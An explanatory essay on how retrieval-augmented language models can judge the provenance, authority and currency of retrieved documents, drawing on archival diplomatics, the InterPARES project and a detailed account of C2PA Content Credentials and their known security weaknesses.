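# How language models should judge the authority and currency of the sources they retrieve

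## What makes a record trustworthy, and what a retrieving model can see

A large language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing. It lacks information about anything that happened after its training ended and anything that was never public, so developers often connect it to a search system. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system fetches documents when a question is asked and places them in the model's input, and the model answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls RAG the default way to give a model knowledge that its training left out, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news.

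Retrieved documents may contradict one another, be out of date, or be deliberately misleading. Even a system that cites flawlessly needs trustworthy sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) therefore concludes that retrieval moves the problem of trust without removing it.

Archivists have worked for centuries on the closely related problem of deciding which documents can serve as evidence of what happened. Scholars developed the archival criteria without language models in mind, so applying them to a retrieved passage is an inference, and it holds better for some documents than for others.

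### From the question to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into chunks and enters each chunk in an index. The simplest method, as Tang and colleagues explain, cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), often in the middle of a thought. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a query and searches the index. To form the query, it may reword the question, add related terms or split it into smaller questions. Sparse retrieval looks for chunks that share exact words with the query. Dense retrieval converts the query and every chunk into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent meaning, and returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's. Many systems run both and merge the results.

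A re-ranker, which is slower and more exact, then reorders the candidates. Some systems also prune sentences at this point or replace the retrieved text with a summary. The remaining text goes into the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer. A passage is the piece of a document that reaches the model in this way.

In older systems, a designer fixed the sequence of steps in advance. In agentic RAG, the model chooses as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. This helps it judge documents, because it can read one batch of results and then search again to check something, which a pipeline that searches only once cannot do.

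Nearly all of these steps select text for relevance, meaning its similarity to the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, in which the re-ranker sorts by relevance and the system favors recent or domain-relevant sources only when it assembles the final set. A repealed fee schedule that repeats the wording of the question can easily outrank the one now in force.

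Retrieval also removes much of what a human reader would use to judge a document. A chunk from the middle of a letter lacks the letterhead, the signature, the file in which the letter was kept and, usually, the date. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026), written from the standpoint of the humanities, adds that a qualifying clause may end up in the neighbouring chunk, that footnotes are separated from the text they qualify, and that different editions of one work are mixed in the same index.

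Experiments on search show how much a passage depends on such information. A paragraph from a research paper may never mention the paper's title, so a query that names the paper has nothing in the paragraph to match. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that the system found far more of the right evidence after the index was rebuilt with the title in front of every paragraph. *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes* (2026) describes a system that confused chunks under identical headings in different documents, so that a query about one document returned fragments of another. The remedy was a prefix giving the document's name and the headings above the chunk. When the researchers removed the prefix, agreement between two annotators with identical prompts and queries fell from a kappa of 0.45 to 0.04, where zero is the agreement expected by chance.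 Both studies concern finding and recognising the right passage rather than deciding whether to trust it, but a system that cannot tell which document a passage belongs to cannot check who issued it.

Commercial tools keep some of this information. For each page it finds, Anthropic's *web search tool* returns the address, title, content and a field for when the site was last updated, but no field for an author or issuing office. *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) recommends keeping timestamps and authorship with the text, because vector search alone handles time poorly and returns obsolete information.

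A model especially needs to judge documents when they contradict each other or its prior, which is the answer it would give from training alone. Such a disagreement is a knowledge conflict. *Task Matters* (2025) calls a conflict between a passage and the prior a context-memory conflict, and one between passages an inter-context conflict. These established names come from a classification by Xu and colleagues, which also covers models that contradict themselves when a user rephrases a question, though no document is involved there. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noise, outdated documents and deliberately crafted misinformation among the causes of inter-context conflict. To resolve a conflict, the model needs a reason to prefer one document to another, and relevance does not supply one.

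### Forged charters and the study of documents

The archival criteria grew out of efforts to detect forgeries. Luciana Duranti (1989) recounts in *Diplomatics* that a document in the ancient world drew its authenticity from being kept in a temple, treasury, or public office. Eventually people began to deposit forgeries in records offices to make them authentic. Justinian's civil code and later papal decrees introduced practical rules for spotting forgeries, but only for documents of their own time. Older charters, on which rulers and churches based large claims, were not tested until the humanists. Petrarch exposed as forgeries the privileges that Caesar and Nero had supposedly granted to Austria, and Lorenzo Valla did the same for the emperor Constantine's supposed donation to Pope Silvester.

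This detective work became a discipline through a dispute over forgery. In 1675 Daniel van Papenbroeck, of a Jesuit scholarly society in Antwerp, published general principles for testing old parchments. He applied them to the charters of the Frankish kings and declared one a forgery, wrongly in Duranti's account. That discredited a whole class of charters, most of which were held at the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine, replied in 1681 with a treatise that compared about two hundred documents feature by feature, from ink and script to formulas, seals and chancery notes. Diplomatics, the discipline that dates from his book, studies how documents are created, what form they take, how they reach later readers, and how they relate to their makers and to the facts in them.

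One of its lessons is that a record can be correct in form but false in content, or the reverse. An office may follow all its rules and still issue a certificate with the wrong date of birth. Medieval owners who had lost their charters to fire or war sometimes forged new ones, with counterfeit seals, to record rights they really held.

Archivists later adapted diplomatics to digital files, mainly through InterPARES, an international research project on the long-term preservation of authentic electronic records. The project began in 1999 under Duranti's direction, and its fifth phase, from 2021 to 2026, deals with artificial intelligence. In *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, Duranti (2025) counts 101 partner organisations in 42 countries.

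### Reliability and authenticity

Duranti (1995), in *Reliability and Authenticity*, defines a record as a document made or received in the course of an activity. People treat a record as evidence of the activity because it was part of that activity. A record's reliability is its ability to stand for the facts it is about. For example, an official who is shown a reliable certificate of citizenship can act as though the certificate were the fact that the person is a citizen.

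In Duranti's account, reliability has only two sources. One is complete form, meaning that the document has every element its legal and social system requires for it to take effect. The most common of these elements are a date, which ties the maker to the event, and a signature, which makes someone responsible for the content. The other source is a controlled procedure of creation, with rules about who may sign, who else must record the same fact, how the document travels and where it is filed. Duranti compares two memos from a manager to an employee. The manager signs one and sends it through the records office, and a reader can safely act on it. The other goes straight to the employee's email, with no copy to the records office and no request for acknowledgement. It is also an original, but its content needs checking.

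Authenticity is separate from reliability. A record is authentic if it is the document it is presented as and nobody has manipulated, replaced or falsified it since its completion. Authenticity depends on controlled transmission and keeping, and proving it doesn't make a record more reliable than it was when it was created. Duranti gives the example of an email with an electronic seal. If no rule governed what the email had to contain and no procedure governed how it was written, the seal shows that it arrived intact, but readers still can't treat the email as if it were the fact it reports.

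The Roman *gesta municipalia* show how far the two qualities can diverge. Municipal officials transcribed private written agreements into public registers. The officials followed a public procedure that the private parties had not, so a registered copy could be more reliable than the original agreement, even though an original normally deserves more trust than a copy. A simple copy, by contrast, reproduces content without form, date or attestation, and Duranti rates it highly unreliable. By that standard, most retrieved passages are fragments of simple copies.

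Duranti complained that offices in the 1990s put their effort into seals and timestamps while growing careless about how they made records. They risked perfectly preserving documents that nobody had good reason to believe. She argues that users need to know that someone competent made the record in the regular course of work, soon after the facts, and had a duty or a direct interest in getting them right. If a record is both reliable and authentic, readers may presume that its content is true, but that presumption can be wrong, as the certificate with the wrong date of birth shows.

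### Presuming authenticity and verifying it

The InterPARES task force on authenticity, which Heather MacNeil chaired, divided authenticity into identity and integrity. *Providing Grounds for Trust II* (MacNeil, 2002) defines identity as the attributes that distinguish a record from all others, such as its author, addressee, dates and subject matter. Integrity means that the record is complete and uncorrupted in all its essential respects. Which respects are essential depends on the record. An authentic copy of an email may consist only of text, as long as it shows the author, the receivers, the date and the content, but an authentic copy of a map must keep its colours.

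InterPARES also found that, strictly speaking, nobody can preserve an electronic record. An archive stores bits, and software rebuilds the document from them each time someone opens it, so the document can change unnoticed at every retrieval. The project therefore widened the old idea of unbroken custody into a "chain of preservation" that covers storage, retrieval and presentation. RAG adds steps to that chain when it cuts, prunes and summarises documents. By MacNeil's definition, a passage that keeps a rule but loses the exception in the next sentence lacks integrity, even if every remaining character is correct.

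The task force described two ways to establish that a record is authentic. One is a presumption of authenticity, which is an inference from known facts about how the creator made and kept its records. Among other things, an archivist checks whether each record carries its identifying attributes, and whether the creator limits who may alter records and protects them against loss and corruption. The more of the requirements the creator meets, and the more fully, the stronger the presumption. Similarly, Canadian evidence law now lets a party support an electronic document by proving the integrity of the system that stored it.

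When the presumption is weak or has no basis, the archivist verifies the record against other evidence. That may mean comparing it with a copy kept elsewhere, looking for it in a register of incoming mail, analysing its text, studying the log of changes or asking a trusted third party. Even then, MacNeil's standard is circumstantial probability rather than certainty.

The distinction between presumption and verification suits retrieving models well, although InterPARES did not draw it for them. A model that prefers pages from a government's own site is making a crude presumption, which it can apply to every document in a search with almost no effort. To verify a document, the model can open the official register and check whether it contains the same text. This requires another search, so it makes sense to reserve it for cases where the presumption is weak or the stakes are high.

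### The missing question of time

None of these concepts covers currency, which is whether what a document says still applies at the time the question is about. If the holder of the citizenship certificate renounces her citizenship a year later, the certificate remains as reliable and authentic as before, because it is complete, a competent office issued it by the proper procedure, and nobody has altered it. But a model that uses it to answer whether she is a citizen today will be wrong.

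Two lists of the qualities a record should have also leave out currency. *Authenticity or Bust* (Duncan, 2009) gives the four characteristics of an authoritative record under ISO 15489, the international records-management standard, as authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. Duranti's 2025 list has reliability, accuracy, authenticity and usability.

This follows from what archives are for. MacNeil gives the example of a distribution list whose recipients change. When the office hands over its files, it must keep the first version of the list with the records sent under it, because that version shows who received them. Supersession, the replacement of a document or rule by a later one that ends its validity, does not lower the old version's value as evidence of the past. But someone sending a letter today needs the new list. Archival metadata helps by recording several dates for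 a document, but choosing the date that answers the question takes a separate test.

### How far the criteria carry over

Archivists' trust in a record depends on knowing who created it and who has kept it. Most web pages show neither, and a passage taken from such a page includes even less information about its origin.

| Ground for trust | In a well-run archive | In a typical retrieved passage |
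|---|---|---|
| Complete form | Date, signature and letterhead on the document | Often lost when the system cuts the text |
| Controlled creation | A known office with known rules | A title and a web address at most |
| Controlled keeping | A custodian with no reason to alter the record | An index whose upkeep the model cannot inspect |
| Surrounding file | Other records of the same business | Other passages that resemble the question |

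The last row is easy to overlook. An archivist reads a letter alongside earlier and later letters about the same matter, while a model reads a passage alongside others that resembled the query, which may come from another country or decade.

Many web pages are not records in Duranti's sense because they were not part of any transaction. Duranti warned in 1989 that diplomatic analysis reveals little about personal writing, which need not follow rules of form. Machine-written pages are even harder to judge because, as Duranti notes, existing legal frameworks do not treat an AI system as an author responsible for the actions it documents, so no one is accountable for a page that a model produced and nobody signed.

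InterPARES worked with organisations that wanted to keep good records, yet a surprising number of the live systems it studied did not appear to contain records, because their contents kept changing and had no fixed form. The task force also tried to identify which features of form go with authenticity in which types of record, but MacNeil reports that it failed. Required features turned out to depend on the institution and the procedure. This is a reason not to give a model a universal checklist of features such as letterheads and seals. For documents that change constantly, MacNeil suggests asking whether the system can track the changes. A web page with a public revision history would pass that test, unlike an ordinary page.

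Archival standards apply best to retrieval when someone acts as custodian of the collection. A company that lets a model search only its own approved manuals, or a ministry that limits it to official texts, has done much of the archivist's work in advance. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* observes that a curated collection cannot answer every question, while the open web has material on almost any subject but is very uneven in quality. Even a curated collection offers limited means of proving where its contents came from. The cloud platforms examined in *Beyond Training* (2026) can log which documents a model retrieved, but none of the four vendors offers cryptographic provenance for the collection itself.

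Frances Corry has traced how archival ideas of provenance (the history of a document's origin, changes and custody) already shape the way researchers document training datasets, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026).

### The objection that these are one culture's rules

MacNeil (2001) raises a deeper objection from inside the archival profession. *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World* traces reliability and authenticity to seventeenth-century ideas about evidence, above all John Locke's. Locke graded testimony by the number, skill and integrity of the witnesses and by how well their accounts agreed. This approach rested on the assumption that any unbiased person who saw the same evidence would reach the same conclusion. Law and history adopted these ideas, and archival science took them over in the nineteenth century.

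Postmodern critics reply that records help shape what later readers believe happened, rather than simply reflecting it. Michel Foucault argued that every society has its own rules about who may say what counts as true. The archival criteria fit that description rather closely, since they rank written records above oral ones and treat offices as trustworthy. Even a signature, which assigns responsibility, also discourages further questions about whether the signer told the truth.

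MacNeil accepts much of this but keeps the criteria. She cites the historian Carlo Ginzburg, who thinks it equally untenable to treat a text as an open window onto reality or as a brick wall that blocks all access to it. Nancy Partner argues more bluntly that no one considered sane accepts the consequences of believing that nothing outside language can be known. Statements can also be provisionally true, meaning they are supported well enough to act on in given circumstances. A society that wants its officials to account for their actions also needs some standard for the records of those actions. MacNeil ends close to pragmatism, treating truth as the point where people agree to stop an inquiry, though later objections may reopen it.

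These replies justify the criteria as working rules, which is all a retrieving model needs, but not as a neutral ranking of everyone's testimony. A model that marked down every source without an office and a signature would discount communities that kept their history orally, and it would favour an institution's file over the testimony of people the institution had wronged. The InterPARES scheme partly guards against this. Under it, missing marks weaken the presumption in a record's favour and prompt verification, but they do not show that the content is false.

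### Archives that already have assistants

The European Parliament's archives and the National Library of Luxembourg offer chat assistants that use RAG to search their records, and archives in the United States and Portugal have planned or piloted their own. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of "instant history"* (Finn and Khosrowi, 2026) examines how institutions present these tools. Archives are a very favorable setting for judging whether a record is trustworthy, because the creators are known and a professional custodian looks after the documents.

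Much of the record still doesn't reach the reader. The Parliament's assistant answers from at most ten documents, which it selects from 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million. Scanning loses revealing changes of ink or handwriting, and automatic text recognition introduces errors. The assistant then merges the documents into one fluent reply. Even so, the Parliament announced on its website that its archives "now speak directly to citizens", and the American pilot used the title "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some of the archive's staff. One member of the public welcomed what they saw as unfiltered history.

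Finn and Khosrowi want providers to state how many documents an answer draws on and to separate finding sources from interpreting them. They would rather call the output a "document synthesis" than an answer. Their argument is conceptual and draws on interfaces, announcements and public comments. They do not measure how often users are misled, and they grant that the assistants sometimes flag possible bias in the documents they select. Even without that measurement, the figures for the Parliament show that good custody can give each of the ten documents a strong presumption of authenticity without assuring that those ten fairly represent the other million and a half.

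### The order of the checks

The order matters because later checks use the results of earlier ones. Nobody can judge an issuer's competence before knowing who the issuer is, and the number of sources that agree means little before knowing which of them copied the others.

1. Where does the document come from, and has anyone altered it?
2. Does its issuer have authority over the matter?
3. Do its claims hold up, whatever its air of rigour?
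4. Does it still apply at the time the question is about?
5. Do the sources that agree with it know the matter independently?
6. Could someone have planted it to change the answer?
7. How much should it count against the model's prior?
8. If sources still disagree, what should the answer tell the user?

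## Establishing where a document comes from and whether it was altered

To check a text's origin and look for alterations, a system first needs to know which document the text is supposed to be. If a passage is presented as part of a ministry's fee schedule, the system needs to identify the ministry, schedule and edition before it can check the passage for changes.

### The attributes that identify a record

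InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) sets out eight benchmark requirements (A.1 to A.8) for presuming that an organisation's records are authentic. A.1 lists the attributes that should be explicitly stated for every record and inseparably linked to it. It distinguishes three roles that a byline usually merges. The author has the authority to issue the record, the writer words its content, and the originator holds the electronic address it was sent from. When a press officer drafts a minister's statement and an agency sends it from its own account, the minister is the author, the press officer is the writer, and the agency is the originator.

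A.1 also covers the dates when the record was written, sent, received and filed, and its "archival bond", the link to earlier and later records of the same activity. A file number or classification code usually expresses that link. InterPARES wrote the list for offices that keep records, so the web equivalents in this table are analogies.

| Attribute in A.1 | What a web page or file offers | How easily someone can fake it |
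|---|---|---|
| Author and writer | A byline, or a name in the file's metadata | Very easily, by typing a name |
| Originator | The domain in the web address | With more effort, though a look-alike domain is cheap |
| Addressee | Usually nothing on a public page | Very easily |
| Action or matter | A title or reference number | Easily, but the issuer's register may expose a false number |
| Dates | A printed date, metadata, the server's date of last change | Easily for the publisher, less so for a date recorded by an independent web archive |
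| Archival bond | A case number, links to related documents | Easily for outgoing links, with difficulty for a link from the issuer's own index |
| Attachments | Linked annexes and files | Easily, by dropping or swapping one |
| Handling office and office responsible for the official copy | A department's name in the footer | Very easily |
| Annotations | Correction notices, comments | Easily, by leaving them out |
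| Technical modifications | Sometimes the name of the software, rarely a history | Easily, unless someone has signed the history |

A page's publisher controls most of the information that identifies it. Metadata inside a file is not much more reliable. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that anyone can edit unsigned metadata in common formats such as Exif, which cameras use. Most evidence that is hard to forge is found outside the document, in records of who controls the domain, the issuer's register or a web archive's captures. The retrieval system has to collect this evidence when it fetches the page, because the passage that reaches the model will not contain it.

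Even official systems commonly omit some of these attributes. In its case studies, InterPARES found very little consistency in how organisations captured them, and many systems did not record the archival bond at all.

The other requirements concern procedures. The organisation should control and log who creates, changes or destroys records (A.2), and protect them against loss and corruption (A.3) and against ageing media and software (A.4). It should also specify the form of its documents (A.5), decide who authenticates which records (A.6), identify the official copy (A.7) and hand over the necessary documentation when records leave the live system (A.8). A company that indexes its own files can check all of this, but a search engine can observe almost none of it on someone else's website.

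### Which copy is authoritative

The same text often appears at many addresses. Under InterPARES requirement A.7, an organisation that keeps several copies of a record needs a procedure for identifying the authoritative one. This is the copy the organisation treats as official and usually protects with controls that the others lack. The organisation makes one office responsible for keeping it, which reduces duplication and makes someone accountable. A record that serves several purposes can have more than one authoritative copy.

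When a model finds a copy of a document on the web, it can ask who would have to correct that copy if it were wrong. A law firm that reposts a ministry's fee schedule may reproduce it perfectly but has no duty to update the repost when the ministry corrects a figure. A model that retrieves the repost can take the issuer's name and the reference number from it, search the issuer's own site or register, and compare the two texts. If they match, the model should cite the issuer's copy. If they differ, the repost may be an older version or an altered one, and the issuer's copy takes precedence. If the issuer's copy has disappeared, the repost may be the best evidence left, and the model should say that it is a copy.

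Some pages carry a tag that gives their preferred address. The tag is helpful when it points from a repost to the issuer, but whoever runs the page writes the tag, so a tag that lists its own page as the original proves nothing. A system that skips this check cites mirrors and aggregators even though the issuer publishes the text itself.

Most passages in a search index come from simple copies, which keep only the content. Archivists also recognise an imitative copy, which reproduces content and form but can still be recognised as a copy, and a copy in the form of the original, which is identical to it. Any of the three counts as authentic if the official preserver attests that it conforms to the record. Losing the layout during text extraction therefore does not by itself prevent a copy from being authentic, but a typical index has no one who attests to the copy and can support that attestation.

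Under InterPARES requirement B.2, the preserver documents when a copy was made, who was responsible, how the copy relates to the source, how copying affected its form and content, and where it is known to fall short. The operator of an index could keep a similar log for every document, recording its address, when it was fetched, the extraction software, what the software dropped, and a hash of the original file. A hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes that changes if any of them changes. If a table later turns out to have lost its column headings, the operator can use the log to find the original file, which still has them.

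### How Content Credentials work

Requirement A.1 is that attributes must be inseparable from the record. Content Credentials are meant to achieve this with cryptography. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose participants include Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. C2PA (2026) describes the design in version 2.3 of its technical specification, which was published in January and followed by version 2.4 in April.

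A Content Credential, formally called a manifest, consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. Each assertion is a statement about a file. One may give the camera model, another may list edits, and another contains a hash of the file. The software or device that makes the credential puts a hash of each assertion in the claim, then signs the claim with a private key that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate connects that key to a named signer.

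Nested hashes make changes to the file detectable. One assertion contains a hash of the file's protected bytes, the claim contains a hash of each assertion, and the signature covers the claim. If an attacker changes a protected pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the assertion. Rewriting the assertion changes its own hash, which then no longer matches the claim, and rewriting the claim breaks the signature. The attacker needs a signing key to create a valid new signature. The protected bytes may not be the whole file, because the standard allows an exclusion range, a stretch of the file that the hash does not cover.

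C2PA calls the link by hash a hard binding. It also has soft bindings, which survive changes such as resizing. One kind is an invisible watermark, a slight alteration of the picture or sound that can carry an identifier. The other is a fingerprint, a value computed from the content so that near duplicates match. If someone strips the manifest from a file, a validator (the program that checks credentials) can use a watermark or fingerprint to find a stored copy of the manifest.

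A correct signature shows only that the signer had the key. A validator consults a list of certificate authorities to decide whether to trust the signer. It uses a separate list for time-stamping authorities, whose timestamps are meant to show that the document was signed while the certificate was valid. A signature with such a timestamp can remain valid after its certificate expires.

Since version 2.0 of the standard, in January 2024, the default trust list for Content Credentials has been intended for hardware and software. The signer is therefore typically a camera or an editing program, not the photographer, newspaper or ministry a reader might expect. When a person types in a name or a caption, the software lists it as a "gathered" assertion, which the standard does not attribute to the signer. In the terms of A.1, Content Credentials provide strong evidence of technical modifications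 but weak evidence of authorship. Validators should let users add certificate authorities, so an institution such as a library could partly make up for this by adding those that certify the publishers it knows.

### From the camera to the validator

For example, a camera that photographs a damaged bridge can write assertions about itself, add a thumbnail and a hash of the image, sign the claim and embed the manifest in the file.

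A newspaper's picture editor then opens the photograph in a program that supports the standard, crops and brightens it, and removes the location. The program keeps the camera's manifest and records the original photograph as an ingredient, meaning an existing file used in a new one. It also adds a second manifest containing a list of the edits, a hash of the new file and the program's own signature. Later editors may delete certain assertions from an earlier manifest, such as the location here, but they may not change them, and the new claim must declare each deletion.

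When a reader checks the published picture, the validator starts with the newest manifest, since only that one contains a hash of the current file. It verifies the signature, checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing, and may check whether the issuer has revoked it. It then recomputes the hashes of the assertions, examines the ingredients and recomputes the hash of the picture.

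Suppose someone now paints a second crack into the bridge with a program that doesn't follow the standard and leaves the old manifest in place. The hash no longer matches, so validation fails. If the forger instead takes a screenshot of the altered picture, the new file has no manifest to validate. A surviving watermark might still link the screenshot to the newspaper's manifest, but the hash there would not match the screenshot. The watermark would identify the picture's likely source, but the validator could not show what had changed since.

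### What each result justifies

The specification defines separate results for the manifest and for the file. A validator can classify a manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted, and each level includes the one before it.

| Result | What it justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed manifest | The credentials follow the rules of the standard | Whether anyone altered them |
| Valid manifest | The credentials are unchanged since signing, and the certificate was in date | Whether the signer is one that C2PA recognises |
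| Trusted manifest | The signer's certificate comes from an authority on the trust list | Whether the assertions are true |
| File hash matches | The protected bytes are the ones the signer signed | What happened in an exclusion range |
| File hash does not match | The protected bytes changed after signing | Whether the change matters |
| No credentials found | The file carries no manifest now | Whether it ever had one, and whether its content is genuine |

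Everyday usage is looser. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) uses "valid" to mean that neither the credentials nor the content has changed. If a system stores only the word "valid", its records won't show which checks were done.

Under the InterPARES definition of integrity, a document's bits can change as long as its message stays the same. A hash check is stricter. A photograph that a website has recompressed will fail it, although an archivist might accept the photograph as a faithful copy. Anyone who finds a mismatch should therefore compare the file with another copy before concluding that it is a forgery.

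Even a fully successful provenance check does not establish that a document's claims are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes C2PA as a declarative system. A valid signature ties the metadata to a key and shows that the metadata is unmodified, but does not certify that it is accurate. C2PA's guiding principles also rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad".

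### Text, web pages and adoption

Most of what a language model retrieves is text, but the Content Credentials standard did not support plain text until version 2.3, according to C2PA's announcement. It already covered PDF and common Office files. The method for plain text encodes the manifest as invisible characters called Unicode variation selectors and places them in the text itself.

Version 2.4 has three methods for attaching a manifest to text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library from a company that worked on the text standard. A publisher can append the manifest to the end of a text as invisible characters, which survive copying and pasting. For source code and similar files, the publisher can put a visible block in a comment. A web page can carry the manifest in its header or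 link to one stored elsewhere. In principle, a newspaper can therefore sign a web article today. Pages whose advertisements or reader counts change at every visit are harder to sign than a PDF, because the server delivers a different file each time.

Watermarks are a weak fallback for text. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing defeats every text watermarking method and that detection is less reliable on short texts. They analyzed only images, audio and video, where the methods are more mature.

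Adoption is growing from a small base. C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025 to certify products, and it reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed by May 14, 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Recent cameras and phones from Canon, Google, Leica and Nikon can sign pictures, and LinkedIn and YouTube display credentials. California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect and, where feasible, preserve standard provenance data from January 2027, according to Young and colleagues. But the adoption figures don't measure how many documents carry provenance data, and Young and colleagues expected in January 2026 that most files would yield no provenance result until the standard spreads.

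C2PA's guidance is written for people who check a file by uploading it to a verification site or clicking an icon, and it doesn't cover retrieval for language models. Search tools don't obviously support these checks either. For example, Anthropic's web search tool returns no field with a validation result. The standard would allow a retrieval system to supply one, since validators report their findings in machine-readable codes.

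### Why the check has to run outside the model

A model can't validate credentials by reading a passage, because the passage rarely includes the signed data. An extractor that keeps only the readable body of a web page drops the header, which contains the manifest or a link to it. In plain text, the invisible characters that encode the manifest are at the end, so when the system splits the document into chunks, only the last chunk can contain them. Even that chunk would fail validation, because the hash covers the whole document's text.

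The check also requires exact computation on the original bytes, a current trust list and perhaps a query to the certificate's issuer. Ordinary software does this reliably. An agentic model might run a validator as one of its tools, but the model would only be reading the validator's result.

A passage's statement that it has been verified is not verification, because anyone can end a web page with a line saying that C2PA has confirmed a ministry's signature. If the system inserts real validation results into the same block of text, the model can't reliably tell them from fake ones. Archivists hold people to the same standard. InterPARES defines authentication as a declaration by someone entrusted with the authority to make it, so a document's statement about itself does not qualify.

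The system should validate the complete file on arrival, before extraction, and store the result in a field that retrieved text cannot change. Each chunk should then carry a pointer to that result. This recommendation follows from how the standard works and does not rest on experiments with language models. The field should name the signer, the trust list and the validator, and record whether the validator checked for revocation and which parts of the file the hash did not cover. The sign that this step has failed is an answer that calls a source verified when the system's log shows that no validator ran.

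### The security analysis of 2026

Details such as the validator's name matter because validators disagree. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The researchers, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using a mathematical model to search for possible attacks. Their study covered version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance programme.

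The researchers judged the system against five goals. Two are goals C2PA claims to meet: validators can detect tampering with the credentials, and they can detect tampering with the protected part of the file. The researchers added three that they consider essential: the signing device and the validator should agree on the timestamp, validators should agree with one another, and the protection should extend to the entire file. They found that C2PA meets none of the five. Defenders could object, with some justification, to judging C2PA on the three goals it never claimed to meet. But it also fails the two it does claim, because of the way validators treat stolen keys.

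When someone compromises a key, the issuer can revoke its certificate. But the specification makes checking for revocation optional, out of concern for privacy, and permits only a live query about the particular certificate. Under version 2.3, a manifest loses its valid status when this query returns "revoked", so a validator that skips the query won't detect the revocation. The researchers want to make the check mandatory and allow downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which they say protect privacy better.

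The best-documented case of a valid credential on misleading content shows why revocation matters. Adam Horshack demonstrated how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later tested the image, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. A second validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation. This was a demonstration rather than a public fraud, but a retrieval system that used Adobe's result would have treated the image as a real photograph.

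An attacker can also replace a timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Validators display the new date without a warning, so a system should not rely on that date alone to establish when a document was created.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location in the exclusion range, the unprotected part of the file. When the researchers changed the location, a validator certified under C2PA's programme did not detect the change and displayed the false location. C2PA's specification holds signers responsible only for signed assertions, not for other metadata, even where the hash covers it. A signer who wants to vouch for a location must therefore put it in an assertion. This rule is consistent, but a person looking at a validator's screen cannot be expected to know it. A retrieval system can follow the rule by indexing signed assertions and either discarding other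 metadata or marking it as unsigned.

Credentials may also fail validation when a file has not been altered. An image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025, but the same file failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such cases partly to expired certificates and point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Under the specification, indefinite validation is guaranteed only for signatures with a trusted timestamp, which is optional.

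According to the researchers, version 2.3 of the C2PA specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. For example, they had blamed contradictory results partly on missing version numbers, and version 2.3 lets a claim include its specification version, though the field is optional and validators may ignore it. Before the analysis appeared, C2PA (2025) had distinguished its specifications from the products that implement them. That distinction is fair, but it does not answer the criticisms of the timestamp and of optional revocation checks, because these concern what the specification itself permits.

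The sharpest remaining disagreement is about certification. The critics found that the conformance programme relied largely on companies' own reports and did not examine a product's functions or source code. In July 2026, after their analysis, C2PA's guidance still called certification an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly, and did not mention the criticism. Until someone outside the programme audits the certified products, a system's operators would do well to run two validators on important files and treat any disagreement between them as unresolved.

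### Combining signatures, watermarks and fingerprints

In an assessment by Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, Young and colleagues asked which combinations of signed manifests, watermarks and fingerprints would justify high confidence in a file. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure cloud service creates and signs the file, applies all three methods and stores the results in linked databases. They listed what a validator might find after various attacks and errors. For instance, a manifest may match, fail to match or be absent, and a watermark may be undetectable or point to a missing manifest.

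The team identified 60 combinations, of which 20 gave high confidence. All 20 fall into two situations. Either the file carries a manifest that validates and whose hash matches, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. In both cases the confidence comes from the hash, and the watermark is only used to find the manifest. Fingerprints are never enough, because different files can produce the same value, and a person should review any match. The team recommends fingerprints for forensic work.

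The study lists possible combinations without measuring how often each occurs, so one third of the combinations does not mean one third of files. It also assumes that signing takes place in a well-guarded data centre, whereas cameras and other offline devices are easier to attack. This difference largely explains why the Nikon case does not contradict the study's favourable assessment of validated manifests. Version 2.3 supports certificates that reflect how secure the signing environment is, and a system could use this information to weigh a camera's signature differently from a cloud service's.

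Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. In one, an attacker uses an AI tool to change an insignificant detail in a real news photograph. The tool signs a statement that AI modified the picture. A validator that shows only a short label then leads readers to dismiss the whole photograph as a fake, even though every signed statement is true. A better display shows the original thumbnail and marks the edited region.

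An attacker can disguise an AI image as a photograph by stripping its manifest and watermark, taking a screenshot, and signing the screenshot with a stolen certificate, adding an assertion that a camera captured it. Only an up-to-date trust list stops this. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* mentions a related attack on soft bindings, in which forged content is crafted to match a genuine file and so inherits that file's history.

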